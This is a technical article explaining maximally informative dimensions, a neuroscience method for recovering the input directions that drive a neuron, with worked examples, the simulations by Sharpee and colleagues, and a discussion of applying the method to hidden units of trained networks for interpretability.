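# Maximally informative dimensions as a way to find the input directions a trained network unit responds to

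## Neurons, network units and the input directions they respond to

Maximally informative dimensions (MID) is a statistical method from sensory neuroscience. It uses a record of what an animal saw or heard, and of when one of its neurons fired, to search for the few features of the input that determined the firing. Sharpee, Rust and Bialek introduced it in the early 2000s, in *Analyzing neural responses to natural signals*, so that experimenters could probe neurons with photographs and speech instead of the artificial noise that older methods needed. The same search makes sense for the units of an artificial neural network, because each unit also turns a large input into a single number.

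A grey image patch of 30 by 30 pixels is a list of 900 brightness values. Just as two numbers mark a point on a plane, these 900 values mark a point in a 900-dimensional space. An input direction v is a vector of length 1 in that space. It has 900 weights, one per pixel, so it can also be displayed as an image. The projection of a patch x onto v, written v·x, is the sum of each pixel's brightness multiplied by its weight. It is large when the patch is bright where the weights are positive and dark where they are negative. A cell that responds to a vertical edge in one place may depend on the patch through only one such projection, or perhaps two. Patches with the same values for those projections then produce the same probability of a spike, even if they otherwise look different.

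Testing every possible patch is impossible. Even if each pixel could only be black or white, there would be 2^900 patches, a number with 271 digits. A neuron can receive even more patterns of input from other cells. *Computation in a single neuron* (Agüera y Arcas, Fairhall and Bialek, 2002) estimates that there are roughly 2^4000 distinct patterns within 40 milliseconds. Any workable method has to assume something about the cell, and MID assumes that most input directions do not affect its response.

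### The relevant subspace

Suppose a cell depends on K directions v1, ..., vK, and write s1 = v1·x, s2 = v2·x and so on for the projections. The assumption is then

P(spike | x) = P(spike) f(s1, ..., sK).

The left side is the probability of a spike given the input x, and P(spike) is the average of that probability over all inputs. The function f is the nonlinearity. Where f equals 3, the cell is three times as likely to fire as on average, and where f equals 0, it never fires. The function can have any shape, including a threshold, a bump or a product of two projections. The relevant subspace consists of all linear combinations of the smallest set of directions for which the equation holds. Changing the input at right angles to this subspace does not affect the response. With K = 900, the equation holds for any cell, so it is informative only when K is much smaller.

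Given the directions, f follows from Bayes' rule:

f(s1, ..., sK) = P(s1, ..., sK | spike) / P(s1, ..., sK).

An experimenter makes one histogram of the projections that preceded spikes and another of all projections, then divides the first by the second. This is practical for one direction but quickly becomes impractical as directions are added. Meyer, Williamson and colleagues calculated in *Models of Neuronal Stimulus-Response Functions* (2017) that four directions with 25 bins each require 390,625 values.

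When K exceeds 1, data can determine the plane (or its higher-dimensional counterpart) spanned by the relevant directions and the nonlinearity on it, but not the individual directions. For example, a cell's firing might depend on the product s1·s2, where the two directions are at right angles. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gives u = (s1 + s2)/√2 and w = (s1 − s2)/√2, and the same product equals (u² − w²)/2. Describing the cell as multiplying two features is no more correct than describing it as comparing the squares of two others, because both descriptions predict the same response to every input. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck, in *Features and dimensions*, concluded that talk of "the" filter of a cell becomes meaningless once more than one dimension is relevant.

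### Reverse correlation and its Gaussian condition

The classical way to find a single direction is reverse correlation. The experimenter collects the inputs that preceded spikes and averages them, which gives the spike-triggered average:

STA = (1/N) Σ x_n,

where the sum runs over the N inputs that preceded a spike, measured from the mean of all inputs. With Gaussian white noise, in which every pixel varies independently along the same bell curve, the STA points along v1. The reason is geometric. White noise has no preferred direction, so the inputs with any given projection onto v1 scatter evenly around the v1 axis. Their sideways parts cancel in the average. If the noise is Gaussian but neighbouring pixels are correlated, the STA comes out as a blurred version of v1, and multiplying it by the inverse of the inputs' covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of pixels varies together)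 removes the blur.

Symmetry can defeat the STA even under ideal noise. Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck recorded from H1, a motion-sensitive neuron in the fly, while the fly watched moving stripes. Swapping light and dark does not alter the motion, so each film and its negative drove the cell equally, and the average film before a spike showed nothing significant. The remedy is spike-triggered covariance (STC), which looks at spread instead of the mean:

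ΔC = C_spike − C_all.

Here C_spike is the covariance matrix of the inputs that preceded spikes, and C_all is the covariance matrix of all inputs shown. For Gaussian inputs, Bialek and de Ruyter van Steveninck proved that ΔC has at most K nonzero eigenvalues. This means that the spread of the inputs grows or shrinks before a spike along at most K independent directions. The corresponding eigenvectors, once corrected for correlations between pixels, span the relevant subspace, unless a symmetry happens to hide one of the K directions.

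Sharpee and colleagues treat the STA and STC as trustworthy only for Gaussian inputs. Samengo and Gollisch (2012), in *Spike-triggered covariance*, give more precise conditions. For a cell with one relevant direction, the STA requires only spherical symmetry, meaning that inputs of equal length are equally probable. Standard STC requires Gaussian inputs, but a modified version works for any spherical distribution and for stretched versions of one. Photographs satisfy none of these conditions.

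In a toy example where the STA fails, each input is a pair of numbers, and only three inputs occur, equally often: (−1, 1), (0, −2) and (1, 1). The two numbers are uncorrelated. A cell fires exactly when the first number is 1, so the second has no influence on it. The STA is (1, 1), which is 45 degrees from the correct direction, (1, 0). Correcting for the covariance gives (1.5, 0.5), which is still 18 degrees off. Three inputs are too few for any method to single out the right direction, but the error in the STA comes from combining a threshold with a non-Gaussian input, and repeating the same inputs more times would not remove it. If the cell's firing probability had increased linearly with the first number, the STA would have pointed in the right direction.

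### Measuring relevance in bits

MID gets around the Gaussian condition by comparing whole distributions instead of their means or covariances. The yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures in bits how far a distribution p departs from a reference distribution q:

D(p || q) = Σ p_i log2(p_i / q_i).

Suppose the projection onto a direction is high for half of the inputs and low for the other half, and 90% of a cell's spikes follow a high projection. The distribution of high and low projections is (0.9, 0.1) given a spike and (0.5, 0.5) overall. The divergence of the first from the second is 0.9 log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log2(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. It would be zero if spikes followed high and low projections equally often.

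Mutual information, by contrast, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over all responses, including silence. Williamson, Sahani and Pillow (2015) wrote it for a spike-or-silence response as a weighted sum of two KL divergences, one for spikes and one for silence, in *The Equivalence of Information-Theoretic and Likelihood-Based Methods for Neural Dimensionality Reduction*. In the example, 40% of the silent inputs have a high projection, so the divergence for silence is only 0.03 bits. The mutual information is 0.2 × 0.53 + 0.8 × 0.03, or about 0.13 bits per input.

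MID uses only the spike term. The divergence between the inputs that precede spikes and all inputs is the single-spike information, and MID searches for the direction or directions whose projections preserve as much of it as possible. Leaving out the silences loses little information for a cell that fires rarely. Silences contribute about 18% of the total in the example, but their share can be much larger for a cell that fires most of the time.

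### What a hidden unit is, and why its directions matter

A hidden unit is a computing element inside a trained network. It usually multiplies each number it receives by a weight, sums the products, adds a constant, and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the network performs its task, so nobody decides in advance what a particular unit should respond to.

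Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that a perceptron, the classic artificial neuron, has a single relevant dimension, its vector of weights. The relevant direction for a first-layer unit can therefore be read from its weights. In later layers, the weights apply to the outputs of other units rather than to pixels, so what a unit responds to in the original image cannot be read directly from them, even when all the weights are known.

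Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work internally, have practical reasons to ask which input directions a unit responds to. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, describes the inside of a generative model as matrices of billions of numbers that somehow perform cognitive tasks, and he attributes many of the risks of such systems to this opacity. Researchers had become somewhat less interested in studying single units. The main objection, explained in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), is that one unit often activates for seemingly unrelated inputs, a property called polysemanticity, because models represent more concepts in a layer than it has units. Many researchers therefore turned to sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that re-express a layer's activations as a longer list of features, few of which are active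 at once.

More recent evidence favours studying individual units. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that language-model neurons give as sparse a description as autoencoder features do, and that about 100 neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject–verb agreement. If so few units control a behaviour, it is useful to know exactly what each responds to. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current methods typically explain only a narrow subset of capabilities, prompts or neurons. Even a polysemantic unit may have a simple explanation. If it has one relevant direction, it responds to any input that projects strongly onto that direction, and those inputs may have nothing else in common.

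### A recorded neuron and a network unit

Methods from neuroscience transfer fairly easily to networks, but the experimental conditions are very different. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah listed the advantages of studying networks, three of which are directly relevant to MID.

Most neurons respond differently each time the same stimulus is shown, so experimenters repeat stimuli and average the responses. A network unit is deterministic, so one presentation is enough to measure its response to an input. If a "spike" is defined as the activation exceeding some threshold, each input produces a spike either always or never, so f can take only two values, 0 and 1/P(spike).

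Researchers can test a network unit on far more inputs than a biological neuron. According to *Letting the neural code speak* (2026), traditional studies test a neuron with hundreds to thousands of stimuli and may miss the ones that drive it best. Olah describes recording every unit in a network on millions of natural images as routine, and a researcher who needs more data can return to the same units. But testing every possible input is still infeasible. A million queries a second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10^24 of the more than 10^270 possible black-and-white patches. Researchers therefore have to choose which inputs to try, and that choice, the input distribution, affects what any sampling method can find.

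A network unit's weights and gradients can be inspected directly. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) describes "perfect access to every computation" in an artificial system, whereas brains are noisier and harder to reach. The gradient of a unit at an input x lists how fast its activation changes with each component of x. If the activation depends on x only through s1, ..., sK, the chain rule makes the gradient a weighted sum of v1, ..., vK, so every gradient lies inside the relevant subspace. A physiologist can estimate the average gradient of a neuron's firing rate indirectly from spikes, because the STA is proportional to it under Gaussian white noise. For a network unit, software computes the gradient exactly at each input.

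Having full access to a network unit does not guarantee understanding it. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues made this point about neurons whose governing equations biologists already know. One can simulate the spikes that a given input will cause and still struggle to say what the neuron computes.

### What MID takes for granted

Sharpee and colleagues stated their assumptions openly, and each looks different when the object of study is a network unit.

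The relevant subspace must be low-dimensional and flat. Suppose a unit responds to a bright vertical bar, one pixel wide, anywhere in a 30-by-30 patch. A single number, the bar's position, describes the inputs that excite the unit, but the 30 bar images point in 30 different directions, and no flat subspace with fewer than 30 dimensions contains them all. A method that uses only straight directions can therefore need many dimensions to describe a simple rule.

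The method requires a stationary input distribution and a sample that represents it well. Stationarity matters in living animals partly because neurons adapt to the statistics of their stimuli. Sharpee and colleagues suggest interpreting a change in the most informative direction between stimulus sets as a sign of adaptation. A network unit with frozen weights cannot adapt, so if photographs and noise yield different directions for the same unit, the likely explanations are that the search failed, that one set of inputs left part of the unit's behaviour unexplored, or that the unit has more relevant directions than the analysis allowed for. Even millions of images may be an inadequate sample, since a unit may respond to something that hardly ever occurs in them.

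The method of maximally informative dimensions requires the response to be a discrete event, such as a spike or a particular interval between spikes. A network unit's activation is a continuous number, so the researcher has to define an event by choosing a threshold, and that choice can hide a direction the unit responds to. For example, suppose a unit's activation is (1 + s2²) times s1 when s1 is positive and zero otherwise, where s1 and s2 are the input's components along two directions. The activation depends on both components, but whether it is positive depends only on s1. An analysis that counts every positive activation as a spike will therefore never find the s2 direction, however many inputs it uses.

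## A simulated visual neuron shown photographs

Sharpee and colleagues first tested MID on simulated neurons. In a simulation, the experimenter chooses the relevant directions, uses them to generate spikes, and then checks whether the search can recover them from the inputs and spikes alone. With a recorded neuron, nobody can tell how close an estimate is, because the relevant directions aren't known in advance.

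The inputs were patches of 30 by 30 pixels from black-and-white photographs, so the input space had 900 dimensions. Photographs differ from white noise in two ways that matter here. Nearby pixels usually have similar brightness, so patches differ mostly in their coarse patterns of light and dark rather than in fine detail. Extreme brightness values are also much more common than they would be in a bell curve.

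### The objective and its ceiling

Suppose the experimenter guesses a direction v. Projecting every patch onto it gives one number per patch, s = v·x, and two histograms summarize these numbers. The first, P_v(s), covers all the patches, including those that caused spikes. The second, P_v(s | spike), covers only the patches that preceded a spike, and a patch that caused two spikes counts twice. MID scores the guess by the divergence between the two histograms:

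I(v) = Σ P_v(s | spike) log2 [P_v(s | spike) / P_v(s)],

where the sum runs over the bins. Doubling the length of v stretches both histograms equally and leaves the score unchanged, so only the direction of v matters.

No direction can score higher than the single-spike information, which is the same divergence computed on whole patches instead of projections:

I_spike = Σ P(x | spike) log2 [P(x | spike) / P(x)].

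To see why, let r(x) = P(spike | x) / P(spike), which is how many times more likely than average a spike is after patch x. By Bayes' rule, r(x) equals the ratio inside the logarithm, so I_spike is the average of r log2 r over all patches. Suppose we sort the patches into bins by their projection onto v. In each bin, the ratio of the two histograms, f_v(s), is the average of r over the patches in that bin, and I(v) is the average of f_v log2 f_v. Because the curve r log2 r bends upwards everywhere, applying the function to the average of r never gives more than averaging the function's values, so I(v) ≤ I_spike.

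The two are equal only if r is constant within each bin, meaning that all patches with the same projection are equally likely to cause a spike. This holds when v is the cell's only relevant direction. Sharpee (2008), in *Comparison of objective functions for estimating linear-nonlinear models*, also attributes the shortfall for other directions to the projection averaging over differences in firing between inputs that match along v but differ elsewhere.

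A two-pixel example illustrates the bound. Each pixel is bright (+1) or dark (−1), all four combinations are equally common, and the cell fires only when the first pixel is bright. Then r is 2 for two of the inputs and 0 for the other two, and I_spike is 1 bit. Projecting onto the first pixel separates the inputs that cause spikes from those that do not, so the score is the full 1 bit. Projecting onto the second pixel puts one input that causes a spike and one that does not in each bin, so f_v is 1 everywhere and the score is 0. Projecting onto the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 groups the inputs by whether they have two bright pixels (f_v = 2), one (f_v = 1) or none (f_v = 0). Only the first group contributes, so the score is ¼ × 2 × log2 2 = 0.5 bits.

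Bin width matters more than this example suggests. If v is tilted slightly away from the second pixel's axis, the four inputs have four different projections, and with fine enough bins this nearly useless direction would also score 1 bit. Similarly, if every photograph patch had its own bin, every direction would seem to account for all the information. The bins have to be wide enough to pool many patches but narrow enough to follow the nonlinearity. In the 2008 simulations, Sharpee used 16 to 64 bins, with more for cells with sharper thresholds.

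I_spike involves a probability distribution over 900-dimensional patches, but it can be measured without estimating that distribution. Brenner, Strong and colleagues, in *Symbols and synergy in a neural code*, did this by repeating the same stimulus many times. The repeats give the firing rate at each moment, dividing by the average rate gives r, and averaging r log2 r over time gives I_spike. The calculation needs no assumption about which features the cell responds to. They showed a fly the same 10 seconds of motion 350 times and found that a single spike of the neuron H1 carried 1.53 bits.

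With too few repeats, the estimated ceiling is too high because chance clusters of spikes look like responses to the stimulus. Sharpee and colleagues put the excess at about 1/(2 ln 2 × N × P(spike)) bits for N repeats. For a cell that fires on 5% of frames, that is 0.14 bits after 100 repeats. The ceiling also leaves out any information that patterns of several spikes carry. In H1, the whole spike train carried 75 bits per second, compared with the 56 that Brenner and colleagues calculated for spikes contributing independently.

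### Which way to turn the guess

The score is a smooth function of v, so its gradient shows how to improve a guess. Sharpee and colleagues derived it:

∇I(v) = (1/ln 2) ∫ ds P_v(s) [⟨x | s, spike⟩ − ⟨x | s⟩] · (d/ds) f_v(s).

The constant 1/ln 2 comes from measuring information in bits. The published formula omits it, which changes the gradient's length but not its direction.

The integral runs over slices of the input space, each containing all the patches with the same projection s. In the square brackets, ⟨x | s, spike⟩ is the average of the patches in a slice that preceded a spike, and ⟨x | s⟩ is the average of all the patches in that slice. Their difference is a spike-triggered average restricted to one slice. If v is the cell's only relevant direction, every patch in a slice is equally likely to cause a spike, so the difference is zero and the search makes no further correction to v.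 If v is wrong, the difference is an image of something that influenced the cell but that v does not capture.

The slope of f_v determines whether to add that image to v or subtract it. Where spikes become more likely as s increases, adding it raises the projections of the patches that caused spikes and so separates them better from the rest, while subtracting it separates them better where spikes become less likely. A slice where f_v is flat contributes nothing, and P_v(s) gives more weight to slices that contain more patches.

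In the two-pixel example, the search starts from the diagonal guess. The middle slice contains (1, −1), which causes a spike, and (−1, 1), which does not. The spike-triggered average in this slice is (1, −1), the overall average is (0, 0), and f_v is rising. The gradient therefore points along (1, −1), and a step that way turns the guess towards the first pixel's axis, which is the right answer. The step is always at right angles to v, so it rotates the guess without stretching it, because both averages in a slice have the same projection onto v and their difference has none.

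### The search

The procedure for one direction is short:

1. Choose one of the presented patches at random and use it as the first v.
2. Project all the patches onto v, build the two histograms, and compute I(v) and its gradient.
3. Search along the line of the gradient for the point with the highest score, but occasionally accept a point with a lower one.
4. Go back to step 2, accepting lower scores less and less often.

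The search sometimes accepts lower scores, a technique called simulated annealing, to avoid getting stuck on a minor peak. The probability of accepting a worse point is proportional to exp(−loss/T), where the loss is the drop in I and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Sharpee and colleagues started at T = 1 and cut it by 5% after each line search. At the start, a loss of 0.1 bits reduces the chance of acceptance by only about 10%. After 90 line searches, T has fallen to about 0.01, and the same loss makes acceptance about 20,000 times less likely. The algorithm gave reproducible results from different starting points and with different simulated spike trains, though they did not claim it was the most efficient one.

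A random patch is a much better starting point for the search with photographs than with white noise. With white noise in 900 dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the true one and captures on average about 1/900 of the information. The gradient there is so small that sampling noise swamps it. In photographs, coarse patterns dominate the projection onto almost any direction, so the projections onto two unrelated directions tend to be correlated. For Gaussian noise with a spectrum like that of photographs, Sharpee and colleagues estimated the average squared correlation at 4π/(ln D)², where D is the number of input dimensions. That is about 0.27 for D = 900, against 0.001 for white noise.

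A search with 900 adjustable weights can also fit chance patterns in the sample. In the later simulations, Sharpee guarded against this by setting aside a quarter of the data, checking the score on it after each of 1,000 line searches, and averaging the results from four different choices of which quarter to set aside.

### The model simple cell

The first simulated neuron imitated a simple cell, a type of neuron in the primary visual cortex that responds to an edge or stripe at a particular angle and position. It had one relevant direction v1, a small striped pattern. It fired when the projection s1 plus some random noise exceeded a threshold:

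P(spike | x) = P(s1 + ξ > θ).

The noise ξ followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.31, and the threshold θ was 1.84, both in units of the standard deviation of s1. A patch at the threshold caused a spike half the time, and one 0.31 units above it did so 84% of the time. The cell fired on about 5% of patches, and the data set contained about 50,000 spikes, which implies about a million patches.

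Sharpee and colleagues measured success by the overlap between the estimated direction and v1, which is their dot product. It equals 1 for a perfect match and 0 for directions at right angles. MID reached an overlap of 0.920 ± 0.006, which corresponds to an angle of 23 degrees. Dividing the two histograms along the estimated direction then gave a nonlinearity close to the one that generated the spikes.

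The spike-triggered average did far worse, even though Sharpee and colleagues removed the randomness of spiking from its calculation. Instead of counting simulated spikes, they weighted each patch by its true firing probability, which an experimenter would not know. The average was a blurred version of the filter. Multiplying it by the inverse covariance matrix to remove the blur gave a direction 82 degrees from the true filter, an overlap of only 0.14. A random direction typically has an overlap of about 0.03.

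This comparison is somewhat unfair to the older method, because careful experimenters regularize the correction. They leave out the fine patterns that hardly vary in photographs, since the inverse covariance matrix greatly amplifies those patterns and any noise in them. Sharpee tested this version in 2008 on a similar cell with a threshold of 2 and noise of 0.5, again with about 50,000 spikes. The plain decorrelated average had an overlap of 0.25, the regularized one 0.8 and MID 0.98. Regularization removes most of the difference in overlap, but 0.8 still corresponds to an error of 37 degrees, compared with 11 for MID. The remaining error can also be systematic. Sharpee notes that the preferred angle of the stripes is distorted less than their preferred spacing.

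The logarithm in the objective is not essential. Sharpee also maximized the average of f_v², which is equivalent to choosing the direction that predicts the spikes with the smallest squared error, and this too reached 0.98. Both objectives estimate the nonlinearity anew for each trial direction instead of assuming its shape. But Sharpee proved that maximizing information gives the smallest errors among the Rényi divergences, a family of related objectives, when spikes are plentiful. In simulations with few spikes, its errors were slightly but significantly smaller than those of least squares.

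### Why decorrelation fails

As in the toy example with three inputs, the noise-free average went wrong because the inputs are non-Gaussian and the response is nonlinear. Sharpee and colleagues derived the form of the error in an appendix.

For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance matrix C, any smooth function F satisfies

⟨x F(x)⟩ = C ⟨∇F(x)⟩.

The spike-triggered average is ⟨x r(x)⟩. For a cell with one relevant direction, r(x) = f(s1), and the gradient of f(s1) is f′(s1) times v1. The average is therefore a number times C v1, and multiplying by the inverse of C leaves a multiple of v1. The shape of f affects only the number, so the correction works for a threshold as well as for a straight line.

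Now let the inputs depart slightly from a Gaussian distribution P0:

P(x) ∝ P0(x) exp(εH(x)).

The function H describes where inputs are more or less common than the Gaussian predicts, and ε is the size of the departure. H leaves the mean and covariance unchanged, so neither of them reveals the difference. To first order in ε, the corrected average becomes

C⁻¹ STA = const × v1 + ε ⟨[f(s1) − s1⟨f′⟩] ∇H(x)⟩.

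The second term is the error. Its direction depends on ∇H, which is a property of the photographs and need not line up with the cell's filter. Its size depends on the expression in square brackets, which is the nonlinearity minus a straight line. If f is a straight line, only a constant remains in the brackets, and the average of ∇H is zero because H does not shift the mean. The error therefore disappears if either the inputs are Gaussian or the response is linear.

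Simulations confirmed both exceptions. When Sharpee and colleagues replaced the photographs with Gaussian noise that had the same covariance matrix, the correction recovered the filter, so strong correlations between pixels were not enough to cause the failure. They also kept the photographs and varied the cell's noise. With noise about six times the spread of s1, the threshold blurred into a nearly straight line, and the correction worked on noise-free averages. As the noise fell to 0.61 and then 0.06 times that spread, the recovered filter got worse. The older method was therefore least accurate for the most reliable cells, and a thresholded network unit is the extreme case because it has no noise.

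MID avoids the error by comparing photographs that have the same projection onto v. In each slice, the gradient takes the average of the photographs that triggered spikes and subtracts the measured average of all photographs in that slice, rather than the average a Gaussian formula would predict. When v is correct, any peculiarity of the photographs appears in both averages and cancels.

### How the error shrinks with more spikes

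MID's own error in the simple-cell simulation had a different source, the limited number of spikes. With endless data, the score would peak exactly at v1. With a finite sample, the histograms are slightly ragged, the gradient at v1 is not quite zero, and the peak moves a little to one side. How far it moves depends on the random gradient and on how sharply the score curves around its peak. Sharpee and colleagues combined the two into

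1 − overlap ≈ Tr′[A⁻¹] / (2 N_spike ln 2) ~ D / (2 N_spike).

The matrix A describes the curvature of the score at its peak. Tr′ sums the diagonal entries of the inverse of A, leaving out the direction v1. The expression on the right is a rule of thumb in which the error grows with the number of input dimensions and shrinks with the number of spikes. A spike-triggered average under Gaussian noise has an error of the same order, so dropping the Gaussian condition requires little extra data.

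For 900 dimensions and 50,000 spikes, the rule gives an error of 900/100,000 = 0.009, or an overlap of 0.991. The error in the simulation was 0.08, about nine times as large. The rule is therefore useful for scaling a known error, but not for predicting the error when none has been measured.

The curvature probably explains the discrepancy. A depends on how much the inputs vary in each direction, and photographs vary very little in their fine patterns. Adding some fine pattern to v therefore hardly changes any projection or lowers the score, which leaves the search little signal for removing it. Consistent with this, Sharpee and colleagues found that the score stayed almost constant during the search while the overlap continued to improve. An estimate can thus predict responses to photographs almost perfectly and still contain spurious fine detail, which would matter to anyone who viewed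 the filter as an image or tested it with other inputs.

If the error keeps shrinking in proportion to 1/N_spike, reducing it from 0.08 to 0.01 takes eight times as much data, or 400,000 spikes and about eight million patches. At 30 patches a second, a physiologist would have to record one cell continuously for about three days. Running a network unit on that many patches takes only a modest amount of computation.

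In one set of simulations, the formula held above roughly 30,000 spikes, and with fewer spikes the errors were smaller than it predicted. Sharpee later examined cells with 900 input dimensions and between roughly 900 and 9,000 spikes. MID generally reached overlaps of 0.7 or more, although at the lowest spike counts it was sometimes no better than methods based on the spike-triggered average.

### A cell with two relevant directions

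The second simulated neuron imitated a complex cell, which responds to stripes at a particular angle wherever they fall within a small region. It had two relevant directions, both striped patterns, with the stripes of one shifted by a quarter of a cycle from those of the other. The cell fired if either projection was large, whether positive or negative:

spike if |s1| > θ + ξ1 or |s2| > θ + ξ2.

The threshold was 0.61 and the noise 0.31, in the same units as before. As with the fly's H1 neuron, symmetry makes the spike-triggered average zero.

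Sharpee and colleagues first looked for a single direction, and the best one they found accounted for about 60% of I_spike. A random direction is likely to do as well, because correlations in photographs link it to the relevant directions. For correlated inputs, the percentage of information explained therefore means little unless it is compared with the percentage for random directions.

The shortfall of 40% showed that one direction was not enough. If the gap between the best score and I_spike is larger than sampling error can explain, the next step is to add a direction and search again. With two directions, the histograms become two-dimensional, with one bin for each combination of the two projections, and the score is still the divergence between the histograms. The search adjusts both directions together because, with photographs, the best single direction may lie partly outside the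 relevant subspace. If the inputs are Gaussian, the search can instead find the directions one at a time, each at right angles to the last. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli* found that joint fitting also helped with recorded neurons, where directions fitted jointly explained more information than directions added in sequence.

The joint search had to cool much more slowly, by 0.5% per line search instead of 5%. Sharpee and colleagues either repeated the cooling four times or reheated the search whenever it settled on a local peak. The two directions it found accounted for about 90% of I_spike. The true pair should account for all of it, but its measured fraction was 0.89 ± 0.11, depending on which pair of axes within the plane they used. The estimate therefore matched the true pair to within the precision of the measurement, and they stopped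 at two directions. With that much uncertainty, they would have missed a third direction that added a few per cent of the information.

One can also run the search with three directions and stop at two if the score does not rise. Directions outside the relevant subspace add no information, so a score that levels off indicates that the search has found all the relevant directions. This avoids the bias in measuring I_spike, but it requires a larger search and many more bins.

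The two recovered directions were mixtures of the original stripes, which describe the plane equally well. Sharpee and colleagues compared the recovered plane with the original using the dot product of their normals, which was 0.82 ± 0.07. A plane in 900 dimensions has no single normal, so they may have used the usual generalization, which multiplies the cosines of the two angles between the planes. If so, 0.82 corresponds to an overlap of about 0.91 per direction, almost the same as for the simple cell. The error of 0.18, against 0.08 for the simple cell, also fits their prediction that two directions roughly double the error for the same number of spikes.

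The map of the nonlinearity on the plane can be incomplete even when the plane itself is recovered accurately. *Maximally informative dimensions*, the earlier conference paper by Sharpee, Rust and Bialek, points out that some combinations of s1 and s2, especially those with large values, never occurred in its photographs. The data therefore leave the cell's response to those combinations undetermined.

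Real cells may not have a low-dimensional relevant subspace, as these simulated cells do by construction. *Retinal processing of natural scenes* (2025) reports that models with one linear filter followed by a threshold fail on natural scenes even in the retina, before the signal reaches the brain. Comparing the best score with I_spike can detect such a failure in a recorded cell because it does not require knowing the true filter.

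### English and Russian speech

The last simulation replaced images with sound. The model neuron imitated a cell in the cochlea, the part of the inner ear that converts sound into nerve signals, and had one relevant direction in a 500-dimensional space. Each input was a stretch of sound pressure values lasting about 11 milliseconds at 44,100 samples per second. Sharpee and colleagues probed the neuron with two recordings of native speakers reading prose, one in English and one in Russian.

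Both recordings were strongly non-Gaussian, and they distributed their power differently across frequencies. As a result, they gave different spike-triggered averages for the same neuron, and neither average matched its true filter. An experimenter relying on those averages might have concluded that the neuron changed its tuning between languages. MID found nearly the same direction from both recordings, and that direction matched the true filter almost perfectly.

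An experimenter can check for this kind of agreement without knowing the filter. The agreement is not proof, because two sets of inputs can have the same gap, such as a sound that neither speaker ever makes.

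## Recorded cortical neurons with many relevant directions

Recorded cells can have many more relevant directions than the simulated cells, which had one or two. Williamson and colleagues cite earlier recordings from the primary visual cortex (V1) of macaques, in which some cells were sensitive to as many as 15 directions. Sharpee and colleagues expected MID to be useful for up to about ten directions, but by 2015 Williamson and colleagues knew of no practical case in which it had recovered more than three.

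### Why the histograms run out of data

MID is hard to use with many directions because it has to estimate how often inputs and spikes fall into each bin of a histogram, and the number of bins grows exponentially with the number of directions. With m bins along each axis, a histogram for p directions has m^p bins. The number of weights grows much more slowly, from 900 for one direction in a 900-dimensional space to 7,200 for eight.

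Dividing each axis into ten bins gives 10 bins for one direction, 1,000 for three and 100 million for eight. If a physiologist shows 33 frames a second and wants an average of ten frames per bin, the recording takes 3 seconds for one direction, 5 minutes for three and 351 days for eight. A more realistic recording of 50,000 frames, about 25 minutes long, leaves at least 99.95% of the bins for eight directions empty.

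If no two frames share a bin, every set of directions gets the same maximum score, so the score cannot be used to separate good sets from bad ones. For a neuron that fires on a tenth of the frames, that score is log2 10, or about 3.3 bits.

The total of m^p bins overstates the difficulty for natural inputs, at least for small p. *Analyzing multicomponent receptive fields from neural responses to natural stimuli*, by Rowekamp and Sharpee, reports tests of MID on simulated cells with one, two and three relevant directions, using up to 11 bins per axis, or up to 1,331 in total. The number of spikes required for a given accuracy grew roughly in proportion to the number of directions, not exponentially. Rowekamp and Sharpee suggest that correlations in natural scenes prevent many combinations of projections from occurring, and empty bins add no noise to the score. Reasonable reconstructions, which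 they defined by the modest standard of an overlap above 0.5, required more spikes than the total number of weights in the directions. Nobody knows whether the proportionality continues beyond three directions.

The number of bins affects the information estimate even for a single direction. Williamson and colleagues simulated a neuron with one relevant direction in a two-dimensional input space and ran MID on 1,000 inputs and 200 spikes. With 80 bins, the estimated information at the peak was more than 1.5 times the true value, and 20 bins also gave a substantial overestimate. With much more data, five bins underestimated the information, so the best number of bins depends on the sample size.

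The upward bias is easier to understand once one knows that MID is equivalent to fitting a Poisson model of spiking by maximum likelihood, as Williamson and colleagues proved. Each bin is then an adjustable parameter, and a superfluous parameter raises the fitted log-likelihood by about half a unit on average. Dividing by the number of spikes and converting to bits gives a rough formula for m bins:

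bias ≈ (m − 1) / (2 N_spike ln 2).

With 200 spikes, the excess is about 0.01 bits for 5 bins and 0.3 bits for 80. Each direction sorts the same spikes into bins differently, so the excess varies with the direction and can shift the peak as well as raise it. Williamson and colleagues recommend choosing the number of bins by cross-validation, which scores each choice on held-out data.

### Searching for one direction at a time

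One can avoid large histograms by finding the most informative direction, then the most informative one at right angles to it, and so on. Eight such searches with ten bins each need only 80 bins in total. However, Rowekamp and Sharpee showed that this procedure is biased with natural inputs.

Even the first direction found can be wrong. Suppose a cell has two relevant directions, and the search has reached v1, the most informative direction in their plane. Among photographs with the same projection onto v1, those that triggered spikes tend to differ from the rest in their projection onto the other relevant direction, v2. If photographs with a large v2 projection also tend to contain some irrelevant pattern, the average spike-triggering photograph contains it too, and the gradient can move the search towards that pattern. With Gaussian inputs, the pattern's strength varies linearly with the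 v2 projection, and its effects on the gradient cancel when summed over all values of the v1 projection, but in photographs the relationship can be nonlinear, so the effects may not cancel.

A search that finds directions one at a time is more likely to get the later ones wrong. Suppose a cell depends strongly on pixel A and weakly on pixel B, while pixel C is irrelevant but nearly always as bright as A. After finding A, the search can still pick C, which is at right angles to A in input space. C alone predicts spikes almost as well as A does, so the search picks it over B, even though C adds nothing once A is known. Correlations between pixels are enough to cause this error, even in Gaussian noise, but one-at-a-time search is safe when the Gaussian noise is uncorrelated.

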